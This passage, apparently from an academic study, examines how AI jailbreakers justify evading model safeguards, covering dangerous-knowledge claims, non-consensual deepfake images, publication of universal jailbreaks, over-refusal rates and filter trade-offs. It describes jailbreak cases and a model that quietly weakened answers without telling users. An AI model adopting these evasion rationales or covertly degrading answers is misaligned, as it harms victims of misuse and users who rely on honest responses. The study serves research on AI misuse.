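Keeping an output private also protects other people less than P13's remark suggests, because the user can act on the output. Inie and colleagues sorted the harms that interviewees mentioned by whether the user wanted the output and whether it affected the user or someone else. They grouped drug recipes, ideas for crimes, tax evasion and cheating at homework as things users deliberately obtain for themselves. Like the story, each of these stays on one screen at first, but a crime has a victim if the user goes through with it, and other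 taxpayers bear the cost of evasion. Inie and colleagues wrote of the "subject" of an output rather than its victim, partly because an answer can help the person who asked for it and harm somebody else.

### Dangerous knowledge

When a jailbreak yields dangerous technical knowledge, jailbreakers usually defend this by saying that the information is already public. Blue41, a project at the computer science department of KU Leuven in Belgium, likewise argues that a successful jailbreak currently provides little that people could not get from search engines, textbooks or online communities. It also expects serious attackers to modify a model of their own once, instead of endlessly looking for new ways around a company's safeguards.

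Even when information is public, having it is different from being able to use it. GNET, which publishes research on extremism and technology, compares this to programming. Programming manuals have been public for decades, but people who know little about code can now build an app by describing it to a model. GNET worries that models could help people make weapons in the same way.

There is some direct evidence for biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The trial assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material, so the people using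 them were in something like the position of a jailbreaker who has already succeeded. Comparing the two groups therefore tests the "already public" claim.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks based on viral reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols and nobody to help them. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, compared with four in the group with models (5.2%). With so few successes, the difference is not meaningful. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the tasks.

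The result supports the "already public" claim. More than nine in ten participants failed even though everyone in the trial had access to the public information. They seem to have lacked practical skill and judgement, and the models did not make up for it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that beginners would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

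However, the group with models did better on four of the five tasks the trial measured. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21. In an analysis added after seeing how few people had finished, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean models slightly reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

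A trial with so few successes could easily have missed an important effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also measured the effect on the average beginner, while the most worrying people are unusually determined or already trained. A trained biologist can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. However, a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that the participants were given.

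Developers have since become more cautious about stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower of two risk thresholds, which covers existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company judged a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, not to have reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. These judgements are weaker evidence about beginners than the laboratory trial is, but they concern models about a year newer than most of those in the trial.

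Governments have become more cautious as well. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported in June that the United States had ordered foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, suspended after someone found a jailbreak. Anthropic said the jailbreak might be narrow, meaning that it would not unlock the model in general. The order is evidence that officials were alarmed, not that anyone was hurt, but such an order would have been hard to imagine in response to the jailbreaks of 2022.

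The denial of injury is doubtful for dangerous knowledge. It was probably close to true for beginners doing laboratory biology with the models of mid-2025, but it may already have been wrong for programming, where the model's output can be the finished product. Because the claim depends on what particular models add, a forum that repeats it for years will eventually be wrong.

### A picture of a real woman

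Making a sexualized picture of a real woman without her consent wrongs her even if nobody acts on the output later, and posting it makes the harm worse.

WIRED reported in *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* (December 2025) that members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak were trading tips for getting Gemini to produce sexual images. Many of the images in the thread showed women who did not exist, and for those the denial of injury holds about as well as it does for the private story. But one user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another user replied with the faked image. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED drew attention to them (Mwende, 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*).

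Nothing suggests that the woman knew about any of this. The user who asked for the picture did not have to claim that she deserved it or would not mind, because she was not there to object. This fits the unseen victim that Sykes and Matza described, although we cannot tell from a one-line request what its writer was thinking. The user may have thought about her and not cared, in which case the user had no guilt to neutralize.

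Blaming the companies would be partly fair. WIRED found in a limited test that simple requests in plain English could turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures, so some users hardly needed a jailbreak. OpenAI told WIRED that earlier in the year it had relaxed some safeguards for adult bodies in nonsexual situations, and that its rules still prohibited altering a person's likeness without consent. Better safeguards might have stopped the picture, but the user chose the photograph and asked for the clothes to be removed.

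Women who discover such pictures often make clear that they were hurt. A press report in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) quotes one who found a sexualized AI image of herself on X that January. She demanded that the poster delete it, and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission". Most victims may never find out. According to the same report, a single forum for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them in 2023, depicting 3,800 people, some of whom presumably still don't know the videos exist.

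Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied where people learn to make these images. They collected 282,154 comments from threads on the message board 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. Guides on 4chan linked to 156 files that each adapt an image model to a particular person. The files targeted 141 celebrities, all women. Private individuals were targets too. When one user asked how to make such images of people they knew, another recommended the same guide and claimed to have used it on "every girl I know".

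It is less clear how much of this involves jailbreaking. Grok made up about 13% of model mentions on 4chan, which Medeiros and colleagues take as a sign that people were jailbreaking general-purpose models. But someone could mention Grok without needing a jailbreak, and most of the resources people asked for were tools for generating images independently, often with open-weight models. The communities overlap, as the thread on r/ChatGPTJailbreak shows, but it would be unfair to treat a typical jailbreaker as a member of these forums.

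The study also gives some idea of how rarely the victims come up. Of 3,683 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned a commercial app for undressing people, only one contained the word "consent". But two thirds of those posts contained referral links, many of which earned credits for the person who shared them, so the count mostly shows that advertisers avoid the subject. The 4chan discussions are more revealing because they show users considering their own legal risk. Users there asked whether a new American law had led to any arrests, pointed out gaps in British law, and moved more extreme material to private channels that they thought the law did not cover.

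The denial of injury is false when students use AI tools to make sexual images of classmates. Medeiros and colleagues note that nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported such cases since 2023. A boy who does this may tell himself that the picture is fake, but it shows a real girl whom people will recognize.

### Using a jailbreak and publishing one

Someone who uses a jailbreak in private can decide what to do with the answer, but publishing the jailbreak lets strangers make that decision for themselves. A hobbyist who posts one may therefore be right that their own use hurt nobody, without knowing what readers did with the post.

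PiunikaWeb put the membership of r/ChatGPTJailbreak at about 229,000. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 members means serious harm. A jailbreak that reached every member would then equip about 23 such people, and its author would never see them. The other members might use it for jokes and stories, and the author would probably hear only from them. An honest author could therefore read every comment and reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the post had done no harm.

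The number 23 is only a rough estimate. Most members probably never read a given post, and if only a tenth did, the number would fall to about two. Companies patch many jailbreaks, and some of the people who mean harm would have found another way to do it. But members can copy a post to other sites, where it reaches people who never joined the forum. What the jailbreak unlocks matters even more. Two malicious readers could do serious harm with a jailbreak that helps people make fake nude images of their classmates, while 23 could do very little with one that only makes a model swear.

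The image forums offer some evidence that sharing knowledge matters. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4chan users made 17,702 requests for images and got what they asked for in only 62 cases, about 0.4%. Someone who wanted a picture of a particular woman usually had to learn to make it. Only 1.3% of posts taught others how to do this, by sharing guides or solving problems. Yet 71 named users began posting images during the study after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had interacted with one of these teachers beforehand.

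That is 56%, and Medeiros and colleagues conclude that disrupting the teachers may deter more than going after the images alone. The conclusion is plausible, but the figure supports it less than it seems to. More than 95% of the posts were anonymous, so the researchers could follow only a small minority of users. People who have already decided to make images are also likely to seek out teachers, and might have learned elsewhere if nobody had answered. It would help to compare the figure with the proportion of other users who had talked to a teacher and never posted an image.

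Hobbyists may hear very little about such consequences. P10 had published a blog post collecting other people's jailbreaks, and recalled someone complaining that by publicizing them "I was making it like a new passion". Inie and colleagues report that this was the only negative feedback any of their 28 interviewees described, and that it happened once. It is quite possible that the early jailbreaks did almost no harm, but there would also be few complaints if the people harmed never learned where the method came from, so having so few complaints is poor evidence either way.

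The resale of unrestricted AI to criminals shows that some people will pay for what jailbreaks provide. Sophos found one such service, Luciferus, on a hacking forum, where its seller advertised subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, according to Markovic. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied the code, which the researchers did not run. However, Luciferus probably didn't come from the hobbyists, and services like it would survive if they stopped posting. Its seller marketed it as an alternative to jailbreaking, and Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it ran on an open-weight model from Alibaba.

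Kriminal.ai is a harder case for the claim that jailbreaks hurt nobody, because it depends on a jailbreak of Grok and, according to Todd, promises criminals "no filters, no guardrails". Its operators may have written the jailbreak themselves or taken it from a public post by somebody who thought it was harmless.

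## Why do they blame the companies, and what cause do they claim?

A jailbreaker who admits that a method could hurt somebody may still say that the company has no right to set the rule, or that breaking it serves a more important cause. Sykes and Matza called complaints like the first condemnation of the condemners, and claims like the second an appeal to higher loyalties. Complaints about the company are also a denial of the victim if the jailbreaker thinks the company deserves to suffer. Someone who believes these justifications may feel proud of the act as well as free of blame.

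The fullest public statements of such views come from an anonymous jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator. Pliny founded BASI, a Discord server with about 40,000 members, and has a reputation for breaking new models almost immediately. Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI introduced it on the morning of 13 May 2024, according to VentureBeat, which then interviewed Pliny by direct message. Pliny gave two longer interviews in December 2025, published in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) and TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025). These interviews are good evidence of how jailbreakers argue their case when asked, but poor evidence of what a typical forum member believes, because Pliny is an unusual jailbreaker who does paid testing work and has a public image to look after.

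### The charges

Pliny's main charge is censorship. On TWiT, Pliny objected to companies that see themselves as "arbiters of that which is acceptable, of morality itself", and in June 2026 Pliny used the phrase "thought police" about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Jeff Jarvis, one of TWiT's hosts, compared this to Italy in the 1470s, when a Latin scholar offended by a printed version of the Roman author Pliny demanded that the pope censor books before they left the press. After hearing the programme, Downes (2025) wrote in *elder-plinius* that it raised the question of whether safeguards censor AI's users as well as the AI itself.

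A single refusal is much weaker than the pope's veto. If a company's model won't write a limerick, the customer can still write it, just as people can buy a book elsewhere when one bookshop doesn't stock it. The charge of censorship becomes stronger as people do more of their reading and drafting through a few models. Pliny calls chatbots an "exocortex", an outer layer of the brain, and says that a billion people who run their decisions through one deserve a list of its ingredients. If all the leading models refused the same things, they could make some opinions noticeably harder to express. But Pliny also argues that safeguards are futile because anyone can switch to another model. That weakens the charge, because safeguards censor less when switching is easier.

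Another complaint is paternalism, that the company overrules adults for their own good. Pliny told VentureBeat that jailbreaks unlock medical and financial analysis as well as songs and jokes, and the GPT-4o jailbreak let users get a reading of an X-ray. Rules against such uses mostly protect the person asking, so an adult can reasonably resent them. The complaint doesn't apply to a rule against helping with biological weapons, because that rule protects everyone else. But users can't always tell which kind of rule has stopped them. A filter Anthropic built to prevent weapons also blocked people who wanted help with their own lab results, to whom it would have looked like paternalism.

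Companies also hide some of their controls. Anthropic disclosed in one paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes the model's safety tests, that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development (Fortune, 2026). Researchers and developers protested within hours. They had good reason, whatever one thinks of the restriction, because people may rely on a secretly weakened answer when they would have known to look elsewhere after an open refusal. An Anthropic support page now lists "a narrow set" of such tasks among those its safeguards block.

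The charge of hypocrisy is that companies that trained AI on other people's writing without permission are in no position to lecture customers about respecting terms of use. The charge has some factual basis. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. TWiT's hosts, some of them authors, discussed whether to take the money. One of them, Leo Laporte, had books in the pirated collection and was glad that AI had learned from them. But if Anthropic wronged those authors, it owes the money to them, and a stranger who gets past one of its filters does nothing to repay it.

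In these interviews Pliny makes a narrower accusation about jailbreak data. Anthropic had invited the public to break a set of safeguards in eight levels. Pliny got through about half of them, and then a fault in the website let the same old answer pass all the rest. Anthropic fixed the fault, said that nobody had won, and invited people to continue. Pliny asked whether the company would release the data it was "farming from the community for free", and refused to go on unless it did. Anthropic added a prize of $20,000 or $30,000 (Pliny was unsure which) but did not release the data, and Pliny did not return. This complaint is stronger than the one about books because Pliny was among the people whose work the company had collected. It gave Pliny a reason to stop working for Anthropic without pay, and stopping broke no rule.

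Finally, Pliny regards much of what companies call safety as public relations. Pliny told Latent Space that locking down dangerous topics is good engineering and "helps with PR and enterprise clients", but has very little to do with real-world safety, because a seasoned attacker will quickly switch models. The hosts' written summary calls safeguards "security theater". People outside the jailbreak scene have similar suspicions. Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt in June 2026 that Anthropic's warnings about its Mythos models could be seen as the greatest marketing hype ever or as appropriate caution, and that the truth was probably somewhere in between.

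The suspicion is reasonable, since warning people about how capable a product is also advertises it. But a safeguard can be good publicity and still work. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 describes a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. The firm never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got one with help from a second, less capable model, which partly supports Pliny's point about switching. Anthropic hired the testers, and the test covers only one kind of misuse, but a safeguard built only for show would probably have held up less well.

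Jailbreakers often add that safeguards "lobotomize" a model, making it less capable at everything. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts how users insisted in July that Fable 5 had become dumber. An outside tester found that the model had not changed, but that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to an older model without users realizing it. In September Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, because cybersecurity filters had interfered with unrelated tasks. The users were right that safeguards were making their results worse, although they had misidentified the mechanism.

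### How often do safeguards stop harmless requests?

Over-refusal occurs largely because harmless and harmful requests can look alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. If a company trains its model to refuse more harmful requests, the model may also refuse more harmless ones that resemble them.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of mistake in 21 open-weight models. One of their tests, OR-Bench, includes many harmless prompts that look dangerous. The results varied widely, as these five models show.

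| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), so a model that refused many harmless prompts was no more likely to be good at refusing harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, which supports users who say that much over-refusal is unnecessary. But the models came from different developers with different skill and data, and the comparison doesn't rule out a tradeoff within one company. A developer who loosens a filter may still let more harmful requests through.

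Some of the refusals support the complaint about censorship. Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for debatable content "with a focus on freedom of speech". It also refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Probably nobody at the company wanted either result. But most of the models Al Hasan and Biswas tested are small, and all are well behind the current leading models.

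Newer models do much better on tests of this kind, and over-refusal looks nearly solved on Anthropic's figures. The company tested its models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. It reports that Fable 5.1 refused none when developers connected to it directly and 0.34% on the company's website, claude.ai. Among the recent Claude models it lists, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate on that website, at 1.54%.

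However, Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it applies to customers' queries, and much of the over-refusal now comes from those filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, but the filter still catches a good deal of virology, toxicology and molecular design. A biologist could therefore run into the safeguards all day while a novelist never noticed them, so an average refusal rate describes neither user's experience well.

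### Why a good filter blocks mostly innocent people

Even an accurate filter will block more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one.

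In this example, a blocked user is innocent 99% of the time. One of Grosse and Ebert's respondents protested that they had done nothing wrong, which was probably true, as it would be for nearly everyone else who complained. Such experiences would also be common. If wrongful blocks fell at random, someone who sent 100 innocent requests would have a 63% chance of at least one. Cutting wrongful blocks by 85% would reduce them from 9,999 to about 1,500, which would greatly improve things for users but still leave 16 innocent requests blocked for each harmful one.

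The companies reply that blocking a harmless request does far less harm than letting a dangerous one through. Anthropic says it accepted many wrongful blocks in biology because misuse there could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that its cybersecurity filters block even though the company knows they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company adds that without very broad biology filters, it would have had to delay the model's release by weeks or months.

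In the example, the reply depends heavily on what the filter prevents. If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, 9,999 of them waste nearly 1,700 hours. That loss would clearly be worth accepting to prevent one deliberate epidemic, but not to prevent 95 rude limericks. It also matters whether the blocked users can get the same help elsewhere. If 90 of the 95 can, the filter has prevented at most five harmful acts, or one for about every 2,000 wrongful blocks.

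Anthropic's own statements suggest that the reply is stronger for biology than for some routine work in computer security. The company says its assessments found that Fable 5 could give somebody developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. By contrast, in the jailbreak that led the United States to restrict Fable 5 in June, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. In any case, the user bears the burden of the safety margin and had no say in setting it. One can think both that the company drew the line in roughly the right place and that the user has a legitimate grievance.

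### What a fair complaint excuses

People can use a fair complaint to excuse more than it justifies. Pliny told TWiT about a man, apparently a chemistry professor, who ran a nonprofit for AI research agents and could no longer use Claude because its filter kept blocking harmless work. Pliny used a jailbreak to get the information for him. If the work was as harmless as Pliny says, the complaint justifies nearly everything Pliny did in this case, because the jailbreak only bypassed a mistaken refusal, as far as the story goes.

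But Pliny specialises in the universal jailbreak, which unlocks everything a model's safeguards protect. Pliny's favourite way to check that one has worked is to ask for a methamphetamine recipe. In the worked example, a universal jailbreak that reached every user would let through the 9,999 innocent requests along with the 95 harmful ones. The grievance about over-refusal justifies letting through only the innocent requests, and a person who cites it to justify letting through all of them is using a true statement as a neutralization.

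Pliny answers that societies should prevent harm in the physical world, for instance by restricting sales of pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. This makes sense when a dangerous project requires materials whose sale can be restricted. But it doesn't help the women and schoolgirls who appear in fake nude pictures, because making one takes only a photograph and an AI model.

The company's faults matter even less when someone else is harmed. An avenger who vandalizes a crooked shop at least damages the shop. A jailbreaker may embarrass a company and take up some of its engineers' time, and someone who thinks the company is a hypocrite or a censor may feel that it deserves both. But OpenAI's behaviour has no bearing on what the woman in the sari deserved. Treating the company as the "deserving victim" can hide a second victim whom nobody accuses of anything.

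Pliny shows little sign of wanting to punish the companies. Pliny works for some of them, has said they were impressed, and described their staff as brilliant people who mean well. Pliny seems to be motivated more by competition than by revenge. Pliny told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something", and called each new jailbreak a personal victory over all the researchers and resources on the other side. Pliny would still have that motive even if the companies fixed every fault Pliny complains of. Angrier members of the forums may well think differently, but the interviews with hobbyists contain little evidence on this.

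### Free information

Jailbreakers who appeal to a higher loyalty usually name a cause much larger than the friends and gangs to which Sykes and Matza's delinquents were loyal. Whether such a cause excuses anything depends on whether serving it requires bypassing a safeguard, and then on whether it requires telling everyone else how.

Pliny told TWiT that "information wants to be free and it probably should be in most cases". Mike Elgan, another of the hosts, recognized this as the hacker ethic. The journalist Steven Levy described that ethic in *Hackers* (1984), a history that begins with the students who gathered around MIT's computers in the late 1950s. They believed that access to computers should be unlimited and that all information should be free. They mistrusted authority and judged one another by skill instead of degrees or rank. Some learned to pick locks because they took it as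 an insult when a locked door kept them from a useful tool. The slogan comes from the writer Stewart Brand, who said in 1984 that information also wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable.

Pliny claims to have had no technical background before taking up AI, but Laporte doubted this after hearing so much hacker vocabulary. Either way, Pliny's version of the hacker ethic is milder than the one Levy recorded, since it allows for "maybe a few exceptions". Someone who grants exceptions accepts that some information should stay restricted, but disagrees with the companies about how much and who should decide.

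Jailbreakers often say that the information they extract is already public. If so, the cause of freeing information seldom requires a jailbreak. Extracting a fact from a chatbot does not free it if it is already in a textbook, although the chatbot may be quicker. If the information is not available anywhere else, a jailbreak would release something new, but then nobody can defend the jailbreak by saying that the information was already public.

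The case for evasion is stronger with system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything. Pliny collects and publishes them so that people can see how companies steer the answers they get. If a company keeps its instructions secret, outsiders may have no way to read them except by getting the model to reveal them. The public has a fair claim to know, for example, whether an owner has told a chatbot to flatter him. Even so, the public needs only the instructions. Other people may want the extraction method to check that the text is genuine, but a handful of independent researchers could do that without anyone publishing the method.

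Jarvis suggested that Pliny really wants to free functionality, meaning what a model can do more than what it knows. That seems right, and it explains why Pliny publishes methods. But the slogan is much less persuasive when applied to functionality, because many people who think anyone should be able to read about computer viruses would not want everyone to have a machine that writes them on request.

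### Public safety through exposure

When VentureBeat asked Pliny about people who consider jailbreaking dangerous or unethical, Pliny answered that "offense is the best defense", because testers can find weaknesses and get them patched before they do damage. Pliny called public disclosure of jailbreaks a public service and said that "in a way we're helping do their job for them". Many of the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed also worried that companies and the public trusted these systems too much.

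This cause does require evasion. Nobody can tell whether a safeguard holds without trying to get past it, and the company's own staff won't think of everything. Pliny also complains that even well-known independent researchers struggle to get access to models without safeguards, so they need jailbreaks to study what the models can do. For researchers without that access, breaking a company's terms may be the only practical way to check its claims.

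Publishing the method is harder to justify, because the person who most needs to know about a flaw is the one who can repair it. The Amazon jailbreak was reported to people who could act on it. Within three weeks of the government's order, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government had lifted its restrictions. Nobody had to post the method in a jailbreak forum for this to happen. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, though, and an anonymous hobbyist might have waited much longer for a reply. Anthropic has since opened a channel for outside researchers to submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised to monitor the most important reporting channels around the clock.

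Publication can still be useful if a company ignores a private report or denies the problem. In ordinary software security, researchers commonly give a company a deadline and publish if it does nothing. Pliny says they have made many responsible disclosures, and withheld a jailbreak in July 2026, so Pliny evidently doesn't think safety always requires publication. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly by how easily someone could obtain the technique. On that scale, posting a working method online makes a jailbreak more severe, even if the poster means to warn people.

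Pliny's statements about repairs also weaken the argument for publishing. In 2024 Pliny said that, as far as they knew, no company had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks. In December 2025 Pliny told TWiT that many techniques still worked a year after they had published them. If publication rarely leads to a repair, it gives readers the method while doing little to protect the public. Pliny might reply that this proves safeguards don't work and people should stop relying on them, but one demonstration in front of reliable witnesses could make that point without a library of templates that anyone can copy.

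John V, who runs the BT6 hacker collective with Pliny, told Latent Space that one of Pliny's warnings had proved right. Pliny had written in a public post that criminals could use AI agents to carry out attacks in a particular way, and about eleven months later Anthropic reported attackers doing much the same. John V took this as proof that the companies react too late. Pliny does seem to have seen the danger early, but the post did not prevent the attacks, and no one has shown whether the attackers got the idea from Pliny, from someone else or from their own experiments.

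### Loyalty to fellow users

Pliny calls themselves a white hat, a hacker who works to improve security, but adds, "I serve the people first". This is closer to what Sykes and Matza meant, because "the people" are often specific, such as the chemistry professor, the members of a Discord server who swap advice, and the Character.AI users who lost a scene halfway through a reply.

Evasion may be the quickest way for such people to get help, but it is often not the only way. The professor could have tried a different company's model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can now apply to use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. That may suit a university laboratory, but it does little for a curious teenager, a retired nurse or a freelance programmer, who have no organization to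 apply through. Users who waited from June to August for the biology filter to improve eventually got their answers about lab results, though two months is a long time for someone worried about a symptom.

Pliny could see what the professor wanted, judge it harmless and pass on only that answer, whereas both the professor's colleagues and a would-be poisoner can use a published jailbreak. But Pliny could not have helped thousands of people one at a time, and a public method may be the only help available to those whom a filter blocks every day. That is the best argument for publishing. It is strongest for jailbreaks that unlock a narrow range of harmless things, and it does not support publishing one that unlocks everything.

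Jailbreaks can also make things worse for the users they are meant to help. Anthropic admits that the filter it trained after the Amazon report flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Pliny told TWiT that some companies have trained their models on Pliny's prompts, and elsewhere blamed this kind of training for making models less capable. If so, some of the restrictions that users complain about are responses to jailbreakers. One can blame the companies for responding clumsily, but a jailbreaker acting out of loyalty to users should consider these effects on them.

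They also express loyalty to the community itself. Pliny told Latent Space that contributors deserve to see "the fruits of their collective labors", and John V said that several security start-ups copy material from the BASI server to build products. Demanding open data doesn't require evading anything, though, and the group can put other interests first. John V described its policy as "open source up until we can't be" and said the group usually accepts secrecy when a company requires it in exchange for access to its newest technology.

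### Liberating the AI

Pliny told Latent Space that liberation was "central" to the rest of Pliny's work. This means liberating both users and the AI. Pliny believes that users who think alongside a constrained model will have less free minds. In 2024 Pliny wanted companies to remove the models' "chains", partly to reduce the risk of a future conflict between humans and sentient AI. In 2025 Pliny summed up the message to the companies as "set him free".

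Pliny has had at least one experience that might encourage this view. A voice model Pliny was testing began repeating that it was trapped and wanted Pliny to feel its pain. Pliny found this disturbing but told the story as an example of "AI psychosis", a popular term for losing touch with reality through conversations with chatbots, so Pliny may not have taken the words literally.

Nobody knows whether present models have experiences or interests. Even if they do, it is hard to see how a jailbreak frees them, since it gets a model to follow one user's wishes instead of the company's. Pliny described one prompt as leading a model to say something it doesn't want to say. If the model can really be unwilling, this looks more like coercion than rescue, and if talk of its wishes is only a figure of speech, there is no one to rescue.

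The effect is also brief, because a jailbreak does not change the model's files and the next conversation starts with the same safeguards. Publishing the method would only repeat this brief effect in more conversations. Without a jailbreak, someone who seriously wanted an unrestrained model could permanently alter an open-weight one, and someone worried about the welfare of closed models could press the companies to investigate it. Asking a jailbroken model what it wants would not settle the matter either, because a model that thanks the user for freeing it may only be giving the answer the user worked to get.

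## How do newcomers learn the justifications?

Someone who has just received their first refusal from a model probably has no settled opinion about censorship by AI companies or about setting the models free. If the same person repeats Pliny's arguments six months later, they may have worked them out alone or picked them up from other people along with the jailbreaks. Criminologists have long thought that rule-breakers learn techniques and justifications together.

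### Sutherland and Becker

The best-known version of this idea is the American criminologist Edwin Sutherland's theory of differential association. According to the textbook chapter *Learning Theories*, Sutherland held that people learn crime by communicating with others, mostly within intimate groups, and that they learn rationalizations and attitudes as well as techniques. An experienced shoplifter might show a friend how to defeat a security tag and mention that the shop is insured. Most people hear some opinions that favour obeying the law and others that favour breaking it, and Sutherland expected them to offend if the latter prevailed. Sykes and Matza called this the classic statement of the view that people learn delinquency from others, and their five techniques of neutralization describe part of what people learn.

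In *Becoming a Marihuana User*, the sociologist Howard Becker (1953) used fifty interviews with marijuana users to describe this kind of learning step by step. Beginners first had to learn to inhale properly, or nothing happened. Next they had to notice the effects and connect them with the drug. One musician's band played a single tune for nearly two hours, and the others explained that marijuana changes the sense of time. Finally, beginners had to learn to enjoy the effects, which many found frightening. Experienced users told them that the feeling would pass and that they would come to like it. When one new user became hysterical, a more experienced user said they would give anything to get that high.

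By this point the user could answer yes to the question "Is it fun?" Becker thought the question "Is it moral?" arose as users became aware that society disapproved. This order fits the panel studies, which suggest that excuses do more to keep people breaking rules than to get them started. Becker also argued that the desire to use marijuana developed during the learning, so there was no need to look for a special type of person who becomes a user. He claimed that the three steps had occurred in every case he knew of, and invited others to find an exception.

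### From a first refusal to a reputation

Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a newcomer a dirty joke. She searches for a way around the refusal, finds a forum, pastes someone else's prompt into the chatbot, and gets her joke. She has learned the technique in a few minutes, with less instruction than Becker's beginners needed to smoke marijuana.

A newcomer also has to learn how to interpret a jailbroken answer. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT Into Breaking Its Own Content Guidelines* reports that in early 2023, members of r/ChatGPT were working together on successive versions of one jailbreak. They wanted unfiltered answers that were not simply made up. The article also describes a growing hope among AI enthusiasts that a jailbroken chatbot would reveal some kind of objective truth. One user reported getting ChatGPT to admit that it thinks the earth is flat.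 Somebody else could read the same answer as the output of a program told to behave outrageously. Learning to take it as the model's real opinion is a little like learning to recognize a high. It also makes evasion easier to defend, because hiding the truth is a worse offence than withholding a dirty joke.

Enjoyment seems to need less teaching. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student who ran a website called Jailbreak Chat, compared getting a blocked answer to unlocking the next level of a video game (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*). P13, a participant in the study by Inie and colleagues, tried and failed to get a fight scene between two fictional characters. The model had the characters discuss their feelings and hug instead, which P13 found funnier. Nobody had to teach P13 to enjoy this, and if such cases are common, jailbreaking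 is an exception to Becker's third step.

A newcomer may still need reassurance that nothing bad will happen to her. OpenAI told Metz that it would warn, suspend or ban people who kept asking for prohibited content, and Garbage Day described r/ChatGPT members as increasingly paranoid that the company was watching them. One of Becker's interviewees said that beginners gained confidence from seeing others use the drug without coming to harm. Newcomers to a jailbreak forum could gain confidence in the same way, by seeing that other members still have their accounts.

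Some of the encouragement came from OpenAI itself. Its spokesperson also told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". A newcomer who read this could reasonably conclude that jailbreaking was helpful, and she would have learned that justification from the president of the company whose rules she was breaking.

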